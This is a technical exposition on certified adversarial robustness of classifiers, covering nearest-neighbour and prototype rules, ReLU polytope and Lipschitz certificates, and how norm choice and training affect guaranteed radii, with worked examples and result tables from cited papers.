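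The smallest of these certified radii is at least the L-infinity margin of the best linear classifier. If a linear classifier has margin M, the cubes of half-side M around two training examples with opposite labels lie on different sides of its hyperplane. The cubes can touch but not overlap, so their centres are at least 2M apart in L-infinity distance. The smallest certified radius is half the smallest such distance, so it is at least M.

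The nearest-neighbour rule often has a larger margin than any linear classifier. A linear classifier has to separate the convex hulls of the two classes, which include weighted averages of examples, and these averages can lie much closer to the other class than any example does. In the majority task with three bits, they limit every linear classifier to a margin of 1/3, while the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 1. The two margins are equal when the closest points of the hulls are training examples, as they are with one example per class.

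No classifier of any kind has a larger margin on the training set, by the earlier midpoint argument. On the MNIST digits that Goodfellow compared, this margin is 0.38, which is half the L-infinity distance between the closest pair of different digits.

This comparison concerns only the smallest radius. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with positive examples at 1 and 5 and a negative one at −1. The nearest-neighbour boundary is at 0. A linear classifier with its boundary at −0.9 increases the radius of the example at 1 from 1 to 1.9, but reduces the radius of the example at −1 from 1 to 0.1. The half-distance certificate can also understate the true radius. For the example at 5 it gives 3, but the true radius is 5, because inputs between 0 and 3 are nearest to the example at 1, which is also positive.

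### L2 neighbours under L-infinity attack

Nearest-neighbour programs usually measure L2 distance. An input x is then closer to x⁽ⁱ⁾ than to x⁽ʲ⁾ when

‖x − x⁽ʲ⁾‖₂² − ‖x − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖₂² > 0.

The terms with ‖x‖₂² cancel, leaving a linear function of x with weights 2(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾). Its zero set is the hyperplane that bisects the segment between the two examples at a right angle. The boundary of the whole rule consists of pieces of such hyperplanes.

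At x⁽ⁱ⁾ the linear function has the value ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖₂². Dividing it by the L1 norm of the weights gives the L-infinity distance from x⁽ⁱ⁾ to the bisector:

‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖₂² / (2‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾‖₁).

The smallest value over all examples x⁽ʲ⁾ of the opposite class is a certified radius at x⁽ⁱ⁾, because no smaller perturbation moves the input closer to any of them than to x⁽ⁱ⁾.

This certificate is never larger than half the L-infinity distance to the nearest opposite example, since ‖u‖₂² ≤ ‖u‖∞‖u‖₁ for every vector u. The two are equal when all non-zero differences between the examples have the same size. In pure black-and-white images, pixels differ by 0 or 1, so the radius against any opposite example is 1/2, however many pixels differ. For other data, the certificate can be much smaller than half the distance. For the earlier examples v and −v, with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak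 ones, the bisector is the support vector machine's boundary, so the radius is 0.18, although 1 is possible. The nearest-neighbour rule with L2 neighbours can therefore be less robust than a linear classifier.

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, instead divide half the L2 distance between the classes by √n. The resulting guarantee is never stronger than the one from the bisector formula.

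L2 neighbours can also be the better choice. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers two classes that lie on concentric spheres. As the training examples become denser, the nearest-neighbour boundary approaches the set of points equally far from both classes in the chosen norm. With radii of 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, L2 neighbours give the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 from both classes in L2 distance and 1/28 in L-infinity distance, the largest possible margin in each norm. L-infinity neighbours give a boundary with the same L-infinity margin, but it comes within an L2 distance of 0.1 of the inner sphere.

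Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer this example as proof that no single boundary can be optimal in all norms. The sphere of radius 2 has the largest margin in both L2 and L-infinity, so the example does not prove the claim for those two norms. The claim does hold for the data ±v, because the point (−0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1) lies within both the best L2 margin of v and the best L-infinity margin of −v.

### New inputs need a nearby example

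A new input is rarely identical to a training example. If the nearest training example with the correct label is at distance η and the nearest with the opposite label is at distance D, the same triangle-inequality argument gives a certified radius of (D − η)/2. This radius is zero when the two distances are equal, even if the classes are far apart.

#### How densely the examples must cover the data

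Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as a k-dimensional surface in a space of much higher dimension. The largest radius any classifier can guarantee is r, half the distance between the classes. The nearest-neighbour rule tolerates perturbations smaller than ε everywhere on these surfaces if every point on them has a training example of its class within 2(r − ε). The paper compares this rule with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within r of each training example. A perturbed input must then be within r of an example, so every point on the surfaces needs an example within r − ε, half the distance the nearest-neighbour rule allows.

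The number of examples needed to cover a surface of k dimensions grows like the k-th power of the required closeness, so a factor of two in closeness changes that number by a factor of about 2^k. For two flat parallel surfaces and L2 perturbations, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the idealised training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule. With k = 10 and ε at half the largest possible radius, their formula gives a factor of about 135. The same calculation in the L-infinity norm gives about 58, if one ignores the edges of the surfaces.

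The difference comes from perturbations that leave the surface. A ball around a training example narrows away from its centre, while the region closest to that example extends straight out from the surface until it meets the other class's region halfway. For a flat two-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions, L2 balls can cover the surface and still fill at most 0.4% of the space within one ball radius of it.

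The idealised training may behave arbitrarily outside the balls, but real networks do not. The theorem therefore describes what correct labels inside the balls can guarantee, not how many examples a particular network needs.

#### The cost in high dimensions

How many random examples are enough? Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, answer this for inputs with n coordinates between 0 and 1. They assume that some classifier has an L-infinity robust radius of at least r on all the data. With

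N ≥ 37⌈1/r⌉ⁿ

training examples, the nearest-neighbour rule then has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations smaller than r/2. (The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.)

Their proof divides the input space into K = ⌈1/r⌉ⁿ boxes with sides of at most r. Opposite inputs are at least 2r apart, so a new input has a certified radius of r/2 if its box contains a training example. For a box with probability p, the chance that a new input falls into it and finds it empty is

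p(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ p·exp(−pN) ≤ 1/(eN).

Adding this up over the K boxes gives at most K/(eN), which is just under 1% when N = 37K.

For r = 1/4, the bound requires about 39 million examples when inputs have 10 coordinates and more than 10⁴⁷³ when they have 784. However, only boxes that can contain data count, and if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number of these boxes grows roughly like (1/r)ᵏ.

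Prach and Lampert estimated that k is about 28 for CIFAR-10, based on how quickly the L2 distance to the nearest image falls as the data set grows. At that rate, halving the typical distance takes 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as many images. They estimate that bringing the nearest image within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but even a much smaller number of images would be infeasible to collect.

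For some tasks, no learning algorithm can avoid exponential growth. Prach and Lampert prove this with a version of Nakkiran's second example, in which the label is a function of random signs (+1 or −1) and a linear classifier can also get it from one extra, very small coordinate. In their version, the function is chosen at random from all possible ones and is not given to the learning algorithm. Once an attacker sets the extra coordinate to zero, classifying the input correctly requires the function's value for those particular signs.

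With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep every algorithm's average robust accuracy below 51%. At most 1.2% of the sign patterns occur in the training set, and on the others no algorithm can do better than chance. The nearest-neighbour rule with L-infinity distance fails on new patterns even without an attack, because every training example is at the same distance, 2. Here the projection step discards the one coordinate that made the linear classifier accurate.

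CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this task. Prach and Lampert removed its first 512 principal components, which left about 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly. With only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variance, accuracy was 43%. Directions of small variance therefore carry much of the information that generalises to new images, and a small perturbation can overwrite it. In networks built so that no layer can enlarge a perturbation, doubling the number of training images raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points.

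### Noisy labels and the number of neighbours

These guarantees assume that inputs from different classes never lie close together. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) studied the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k closest examples. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, if an input can have either label, the robust radius there shrinks to zero as the training set grows for any fixed k, including k = 1.

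More data reduces robustness because a small ball around the input eventually contains so many examples that, at some point in the ball, most of the k nearest examples have the less likely label. The attacker only has to move the input to that point. Ordinary error hardly reveals the problem. If 10% of the labels are wrong everywhere, the one-nearest-neighbour rule's ordinary error approaches 18%, while its robust error approaches 100% for every positive ε.

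Wang and colleagues proved that robustness returns if k grows on the order of √(nN ln N), where N is the number of examples and n the number of coordinates. With that many votes, the majority is reliable at all points of the ball at once, and the rule becomes as robust as the best possible classifier for unperturbed inputs. Ignoring any constant factor, the expression is about 23,000 for 60,000 examples with 784 coordinates, or more than a third of the training set. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical and leave open whether k needs to be that large.

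They suggest pruning the training set instead. Their algorithm keeps an example if a clear majority of its neighbours share its label and the same label holds for all examples within a chosen distance s. It then keeps as many of the remaining examples as it can while ensuring that examples with opposite labels are more than s apart. By the half-distance argument, every retained example then has a certified radius of s/2. On three data sets, the pruned rule did at least as well as the ordinary rule and one with adversarial training. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) reports that later work proved that the robust error of nearest-neighbour rules with a related form of pruning approaches the best possible as the data grow.

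Zhang and colleagues studied a classifier that fits a polynomial to the labels in each of many small boxes. They let the probability of a label change smoothly across the input space, so labels are uncertain near the boundary. When that probability changes at most in proportion to distance, they recommend boxes at least on the order of √ε wide for L2 attacks of size ε. With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants, or ten times the size of the attack. Averaging over a wider region smooths the boundary, which leaves fewer inputs close to it.

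For ordinary images, uncertain labels may be a minor problem. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured distances between images of different classes and concluded that very close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. This suggests that the shortage of nearby examples is the greater obstacle for these images.

### Refusing to answer

A nearest-neighbour rule can also abstain when no training example lies within L-infinity distance τ of the input it receives. To get a wrong answer for x, an attacker must then move x to within τ of a training example of the opposite class. A perturbation of size ε can do this only if that example is within τ + ε of x.

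If the classes are at least D apart, any τ below D − ε rules out wrong answers, even for inputs far from all training examples. The rule always answers if an example of the right class lies within τ − ε of x. With τ just below D − ε, this covers every input for which the earlier certificate (D − η)/2 exceeds ε, so the rule never abstains where the ordinary rule had a guarantee. Elsewhere, it abstains instead of making the mistakes the ordinary rule could make.

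The attacker can still force a refusal by moving an input away from the examples. Whether that counts as a success depends on the application, since a refusal may be harmless if a person can look at the picture but not if a car has to react at once. The guarantee also depends on D, which one can estimate only from known examples, and new examples may lie closer to the other class.

High dimension limits this rule as well. In Goodfellow's comparison D was 0.76, so for ε = 0.3 the threshold has to be below 0.46. The rule is then guaranteed to classify a new digit only if some training digit differs from it by less than 0.16 in every pixel. Shifting a stroke by one pixel usually violates this condition, so the rule would probably leave most new digits unclassified.

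### Comparisons with adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss compared the one-nearest-neighbour rule with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for mislabelling clean images and for changing its answer within a ball around them. They made 135 two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs, from the image collections CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The L-infinity limits were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two. The L2 limits were √n times as large, 1.74 and 8.4. The nearest-neighbour rule always measured L2 distance. The table gives average accuracy on test images, with the TRADES settings that did best under L-infinity attack.

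| Images | Rule | Clean | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| | TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| | TRADES | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| | TRADES | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |

TRADES was more robust than the nearest-neighbour rule to the L-infinity attacks it had trained on, but on CIFAR-10 this required searching over 600 settings for each problem. With the recommended settings, its accuracy under L-infinity attack was 58.5%, about the same as the nearest-neighbour rule's. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the nearest-neighbour rule resisted every attack in both norms. Building its search index took about a third of a second, while training TRADES took two hours.

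The L2 balls contain the whole L-infinity cubes and also let the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. The L2 limit of 1.74 is more than three times the 0.5 customary for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Hagai and Weiss nevertheless call the L2 perturbations only slightly different from the L-infinity ones.

On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 85.4% under the L2 attack and 79.4% under the L-infinity attack. These figures contradict each other. The L2 ball contains the L-infinity cube, so robust accuracy on the same images cannot be higher under the L2 attack. The L2 figure must be too high, unless the two tests used very different images. An L2 budget of 8.4 is also enough to turn some digits into training images of another class, such as Goodfellow's 4 and 9, which are 2.83 apart. The CIFAR-10 figures do not contradict each other in this way, but they come from the same evaluation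 and deserve some caution.

Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 CIFAR-10 models from the L-infinity track of RobustBench. The nearest-neighbour rule was more robust than almost all of them under the large L2 attack and, on the training images, under the L-infinity attack. But its accuracy with a realistic number of examples is far too low for them to recommend it for classifying images by their pixels. They suggest looking for neighbours in a space of learned features instead.

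### Prototype classifiers

Instead of storing the whole training set, a classifier can learn a few typical inputs, called prototypes, and return the label of the closest one. Let p₊ be the closest prototype of the right class and p₋ the closest of any other. In every norm,

(‖x − p₋‖ − ‖x − p₊‖)/2

is a certified radius, for the same reason as with training examples. If the classifier measures L2 distance, the bisector gives a certificate directly against L-infinity attacks:

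(‖x − p₋‖₂² − ‖x − p₊‖₂²) / (2‖p₊ − p₋‖₁),

where one takes the smallest value over all prototypes p₋ of other classes.

On MNIST, such certificates can be competitive. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) report in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that Voráček and Hein's 2022 prototype classifier certified 96.2% of the test images against perturbations with an L1 norm of up to 1, compared with 95.0% for the one-nearest-neighbour rule and 94.2% for generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), an older prototype method. A few well-placed prototypes can thus do slightly better than all 60,000 training images. Because of the norm conflict, these L1 results are weak evidence of L-infinity robustness.

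The pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. Khan and colleagues therefore first convert each image into learned features, 16 for MNIST and 64 for photographs, and then classify it using an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine or GLVQ with one prototype per class.

All three classifiers are linear in the features. With one prototype per class, comparing squared L2 distances is equivalent to comparing the linear scores p·z − ‖p‖₂²/2, where z is the feature vector and p is a prototype. Because all three have the same kind of decision boundary, any difference in robustness must come from the learned weights or from how the attacks work.

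A guarantee about feature distances gives one about pixel distances only if the network limits how much it can enlarge a perturbation. If it multiplies L2 distances from x by at most L, a certified L2 radius of R in feature space becomes R/L in pixel space. Khan and colleagues encourage this limit by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network when the features move by more than L times the size of the noise. In the table, "limited" marks networks trained with this penalty. The last column gives the average L2 perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on MNIST. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten easy classes.

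| Classifier of the features | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, clean | Imagenette, clean | L2 change needed, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 0.91 |
| Support vector machine | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 0.91 |
| GLVQ | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 1.57 |
| Linear layer, limited | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% | 1.79 |
| Support vector machine, limited | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 1.79 |
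| GLVQ, limited | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% | 2.93 |

On MNIST, the support vector machine was no more robust than the ordinary linear layer, despite its large margin in feature space. Under projected gradient descent with ε = 0.2, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while all three classifiers without the penalty were close to zero. Simple thresholding did better in the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, even at ε = 0.3, but they used a different version of the attack.

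The advantage was smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the L2 perturbation needed to fool GLVQ was 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, the support vector machine with the penalty was the most robust under projected gradient descent at the perturbation sizes where accuracy was still substantial. The attacks on GLVQ also maximised a different loss from those on the other two classifiers, so part of GLVQ's lead could be due to gradients that were less useful for finding adversarial examples.

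Khan and colleagues emphasise that none of these results is a certificate. The penalty checks only random directions, and the trained networks exceeded the limit L = 0.032 on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. An attacker looks for the direction with the most stretching, which random noise is unlikely to find. Even if the limit held everywhere, it would certify an L2 radius, and the guaranteed L-infinity radius on MNIST would be 28 times smaller.

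## Piecewise-linear classifiers

Nearest-neighbour classifiers with L2 distance and ReLU networks both have decision boundaries made of flat pieces. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum plus a bias and replaces a negative result with zero. The distance formula for linear classifiers applies to each piece separately, but it is hard to find which piece is closest to a given input.

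### Linear regions

A hidden unit is "on" if its weighted sum is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so its score is a linear function of the input x. The points where a first-layer unit switches lie on a hyperplane. As long as no earlier unit switches, a unit in a later layer receives linear functions of x, so the points where it switches also lie on a hyperplane. The inputs with the same on-off pattern as x therefore form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, which has at most one side per hidden unit.

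A small example has two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1.

Its polytopes are the four quadrants of the plane. The score is x₁ + x₂ − 1 where both coordinates are positive, x₁ − 1 where only x₁ is positive, x₂ − 1 where only x₂ is, and −1 where neither is. The decision boundary runs diagonally from (0, 1) to (1, 0), then continues down from (1, 0) and left from (0, 1).

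### The polytope certificate

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, derive a certificate from two distances, both of which follow from a single pass of x through the network:

- d_B is the distance from x to the nearest side of its polytope.
- d_D is the distance from x to the hyperplane where the linear score that applies at x is zero.

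The distance formula gives both. With more than two classes, d_D is the smallest such distance over all competing classes.

The smaller of d_B and d_D is a certified radius. A cube with a half-side below d_B lies inside the polytope, where the network equals a single linear function. If the half-side is also below d_D, this function keeps its sign throughout the cube.

The certificate is exact when d_D ≤ d_B. The polytope then contains a nearest point of the hyperplane, so the network's score is zero there. When d_B is smaller, a unit may switch before the attacker reaches the hyperplane, and the network's decision boundary may lie elsewhere.

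Both cases occur in the example. At (1, 1) the score is 1 and the weights have L1 norm 2, so d_D = 0.5. The nearest side is 1 away, so the certificate of 0.5 is exact, and the attacker reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5). At (2, 0.1) the second unit switches off after a change of only 0.1, so the certificate is 0.1. The extended hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 1 is 0.55 away, but the true radius is 1, because lowering x₂ below 0 has no further effect and the attacker must lower x₁ from 2 to 1.

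The distance to the extended hyperplane, d_D, can also exceed the true radius, so it is not a certificate on its own. The input (−0.1, 0.1) gets the label −1, and the linear score there is x₂ − 1, which gives d_D = 0.9. Raising both coordinates by 0.5 switches on the first unit and brings the score to zero at (0.4, 0.6). The true radius is 0.5.

Searching the neighbouring polytopes can improve the bound. At (2, 0.1), checking only the quadrant below establishes the true radius of 1. Large networks usually have far too many nearby polytopes to search, and computing the exact radius of a ReLU network is NP-hard in general.

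### Training that enlarges the regions

After ordinary training, the polytopes around the data are so small that the certificate says almost nothing. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss, the maximum margin regulariser (MMR):

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D is negative for misclassified examples. The first term pushes the sides of the polytope away from each training example, and the second pushes the decision hyperplane away. In practice, the penalty averages over several of the nearest hyperplanes and gradually concentrates on the closest ones.

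The table shows results for a small convolutional network under L-infinity perturbations. Each range runs from the error that attacks achieved to the error that the certificates could not rule out, measured on 1,000 test images. One of the methods compared, by Wong and Kolter, trains the network on a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | MNIST, clean error | MNIST, robust error at 0.1 | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, robust error at 2/255 |
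|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74–100% | 24.6% | 91–100% |
| Adversarial | 0.8% | 3.0–100% | 27.0% | 52.5–88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter | 1.3% | 4.4% | 38.9% | 46.6–48.0% |
| MMR | 1.7% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 57.5–61.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.2% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 47.9–54.2% |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network may be as robust as any of the others, but its robustness could not be proved for any image in the sample. Adding MMR closed the gap between the bounds. The certified figures come from two other verification methods, which give slightly tighter bounds than the polytope certificate. One is an exact solver that has to consider both states of every hidden unit that could switch inside the cube. Fewer units can switch with MMR, so the solver needed 35 to 79 minutes for 1,000 MNIST images. On the ordinary network it ran for almost 2,000 minutes, with a limit of two minutes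 per image, and settled about 1% of the images. These results date from 2018 and come from small networks, so they don't show what the best certificates can achieve today.

The penalty on d_B seems to improve provability more than robustness. In experiments with L2 perturbations on MNIST, a network trained with only the d_D term had an average certified radius of 0.35, compared with 0.69 for a network trained with the full penalty. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 1.69 against both networks.

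The polytope certificate is exact much more often for some datasets and architectures than for others. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer and L2-based MMR, it gave the exact L2 radius for 99.97% of German traffic signs, 11% of Fashion-MNIST images and 0.2% of MNIST digits. For convolutional networks, the share never exceeded 0.1%.

Where the exact radius is known, it can be used to test whether an attack finds the smallest adversarial perturbation. On 12,596 traffic signs, the Carlini–Wagner attack returned a perturbation at least 10% larger than the minimum in 18.5% of cases and at least 20% larger in 9.1%.

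### Robustness curves and the choice of norm

Robust error depends on both ε and the norm, so *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposes plotting it against ε instead of reporting it at a single value. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses this curve horizontally. For example, each input's L-infinity radius is its L2 radius times ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, which is the same for all inputs.

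The factor does depend on the weights, so two linear classifiers can still change places, as in the earlier example with one strong coordinate.

When the boundary is curved or bent, switching from L2 to L-infinity can change the shape of even a single classifier's robust error curve, because the factor relating the two distances varies with the slope of the boundary near each input. Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with the parabola x₂ = x₁². The inputs (0, −1) and (1.21, −0.46) are both at L2 distance 1 from it. The boundary is horizontal at the point nearest the first input, so that input's L-infinity distance is also 1. The boundary has slope 1 at the point nearest the second input, so that input's L-infinity distance is only 0.71. If half the data lie at each input, robust error jumps from 0 to 100% at ε = 1 in L2, but in L-infinity it already reaches 50% at ε = 0.71. Moving the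 second input out to an L2 distance of 1.2 increases its L-infinity distance to only 0.85, so it becomes more robust than the first input in L2 but remains less robust in L-infinity.

The ranking of trained networks can change in the same way. On traffic signs at ε = 4/255, Croce and colleagues proved an L-infinity robust error of at most 36.6% for Wong and Kolter's training, while ordinary training had at least 63%. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) let the attacker choose between this L-infinity perturbation, an L1 perturbation of size 3 and an L2 perturbation of size 0.2. The robust errors were at least 87.8% for Wong and Kolter's training and 71.5% for ordinary training. Both figures are lower bounds from attacks, so the reversal is likely but not proven.

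#### One certificate for several norms

A linear classifier's L1 and L-infinity radii give a lower bound on its L2 radius. If the classifier has score s at x, its L1 radius is r₁ = s/‖w‖∞ and its L-infinity radius is r∞ = s/‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, the L2 radius is at least √(r₁r∞). With r₁ = 1 and r∞ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.32. For an arbitrary classifier of 784-pixel images with the same two guarantees, the L2 radius could be as small as 0.105.

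The argument carries over to a ReLU network if the L1 and L-infinity balls both lie within the part of the polytope that has the correct label. This part is convex, so it also contains the convex hull of the two balls, and the hull contains the L2 ball of radius √(r₁r∞). Croce and Hein therefore apply the MMR penalty to L1 and L-infinity distances together. Against an attacker who may use any of the three norms, the resulting networks had a robust error between 12.4% and 20.8% on MNIST and between 63.8% and 64.6% on CIFAR-10. For networks trained against L-infinity perturbations alone, the certificates could rule out a successful attack on almost no inputs. The MMR-trained networks had a higher clean error, 3% on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10.

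### A large margin in weight space

Gradient descent on the logistic loss leads a linear classifier to the largest L2 margin, even without a penalty. A similar theorem holds for ReLU networks, but it concerns a different margin. Let θ be the vector of all weights and biases in the network. Suppose multiplying θ by a positive number multiplies the score by a fixed power of that number, and that training has already classified all examples correctly with a low enough loss. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps then converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

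minimise ‖θ‖₂ subject to a score of at least 1 in favour of the correct label on every training example.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for an optimum but need not be one.

In a linear classifier without a bias, θ is just w, and 1/‖w‖₂ is a distance between inputs and the boundary. In a network, a small ‖θ‖₂ means that small weights are enough to produce the required scores, but the boundary may still be close to the data.

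Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that the two can come apart. Their data form k clusters in n dimensions, with nearly perpendicular means of L2 length √n, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The results concern L2 perturbations and networks with one hidden layer:

- A network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies new inputs correctly and tolerates perturbations of length √n/8. Each unit has a negative bias, so it is on only for its own cluster.
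- Every stationary point of the weight-space problem is also accurate on new inputs. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length proportional to √(n/k) changes most of its decisions.

The harmful direction is the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label. The same direction works for almost all inputs and for every network that training could converge to, whatever the number of hidden units. Near the data, these networks behave like a linear classifier that responds to all k means at once, while the robust network responds to only one. The nearest-neighbour rule is also more robust than the trained networks. If the clusters are tight, it is just as accurate as they are and tolerates perturbations of order √n.

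The sizes of the weights show why training tends to produce the fragile solution. Take 100 perpendicular centres of length 1, with 50 in each class. One network has two hidden units, which add up the input's components along the positive and the negative centres respectively, and its score is the first sum minus the second. Another network has a unit max(0, 2μ·x − 1) for each centre μ, with an output weight of 1 for positive centres and −1 for negative ones. Both networks give scores of 1 at the positive centres and −1 at the negative ones. When the scale is divided between the layers to minimise the sum of the squared weights and biases, that sum is about 28 for the first network and 447 for the second. But the first network's L2 radius at each centre is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

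The theorem is stated for L2 perturbations, but it also implies L-infinity bounds for some data. If each coordinate of the cluster means is randomly 1 or −1, the robust network's L2 guarantee of √n/8 implies an L-infinity radius of at least 1/8. The harmful perturbation is spread over all coordinates, so its L-infinity size is at most of order √(ln n / k), which is small when there are many clusters.

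#### Replies

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, show that a different hidden unit can change the outcome. They replace max(0, w·x) with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖₂ᵖ⁻¹,

which responds weakly to inputs that are not closely aligned with w. For K perpendicular centres of length 1, they compare two explicit classifiers. One uses ordinary units aligned with the average of each class and fails at an L2 radius of about 1/√K. The other has one of the new units per centre, with p at least 2, and tolerates nearly √2/2. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can guarantee more.

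Raising each unit's response to a power p keeps many small changes from adding up. Suppose there are 100 centres, half of them in each class, and an attacker moves a positive centre by 0.5 in the harmful direction. Its own unit falls from 1 to 0.95, and each of the 50 negative units rises from 0 to 0.05. With one ordinary unit per centre and no biases, the negative units total 2.5, which exceeds the correct unit's 0.95, so the point is misclassified. With p = 2, the negative units total only 0.125, while the correct unit's response is 0.90.

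Min and Vidal proved these radii for the two classifiers they wrote down. Their claim that training finds these classifiers is partly a conjecture, which they support with experiments. They also report that the new units made shallow networks much more robust on real data.

Frei and colleagues assume that training has reached a low loss, so their result describes only where training ends up. *Feature Averaging* (2024) follows gradient descent from small initial weights over a finite time and also finds a bias toward non-robust networks. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that maximising the margin in this sense does not guarantee robustness.

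### Lipschitz certificates

The polytope certificate fails as soon as a single unit can switch, even if the switch hardly affects the score. A Lipschitz certificate ignores the polytopes and bounds how fast the score can change anywhere. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for any Lp norm. In the L-infinity norm it is

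(highest class score − second-highest class score) / (2L).

The factor of 2 is needed because a perturbation of size ε can lower the highest score by Lε and raise the runner-up by the same amount. A two-class rule with a single score does not need it, so its certificate is |f(x)|/L. For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖₁ and the certificate equals the exact radius.

A simple way to bound L for a network is to multiply the constants of its layers. In the L-infinity norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest L1 norm of any row of its weight matrix, and the constant of the ReLU step is 1. In the example with two hidden units, the first layer has the constant 1 and the second has 2, so L = 2. The certificates compare as follows:

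| Input | Polytope certificate | Lipschitz certificate | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the network's constant because it ignores how layers interact. For instance, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x and has the constant 1, but multiplying the layer constants gives 2. The overestimate can grow with each layer. Researchers therefore limit the constant by design, usually by keeping every layer's constant at 1, and train the network to produce large score gaps. Without such training, the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

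Most of these constructions limit the L2 constant. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which one of them certifies an L2 radius of about 0.24. An ordinary network has a score gap of 10.2 at the same image, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that gap to zero. Dividing the certified radius by √3072 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.0043, or 1.1/255.

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can also restrict what it can compute. A plain ReLU network with norm-limited layers cannot represent the absolute value function at its full slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units. They proved in 2019 that, for the L-infinity norm, such networks can approximate every function with a given Lipschitz constant. For L2, adding a residual connection, which passes a layer's input on alongside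 its output, restores this ability for ReLU networks with a single output.

A certificate also depends on correct software. A common algorithm for estimating a layer's L2 constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of one method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

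### Units that compute L-infinity distances

A network can also have the right constant for the L-infinity norm without any limit on its weights. Each unit stores a vector w and computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b

instead of a weighted sum. By the triangle inequality, moving x by ε in the L-infinity norm changes the output by at most ε. Every output of a layer of such units therefore changes by at most ε, and so does every output of the layers that follow. The whole network is 1-Lipschitz for any choice of w and b, and half the gap between its two highest class scores is a certified radius. It avoids the √n loss of converting an L2 certificate.

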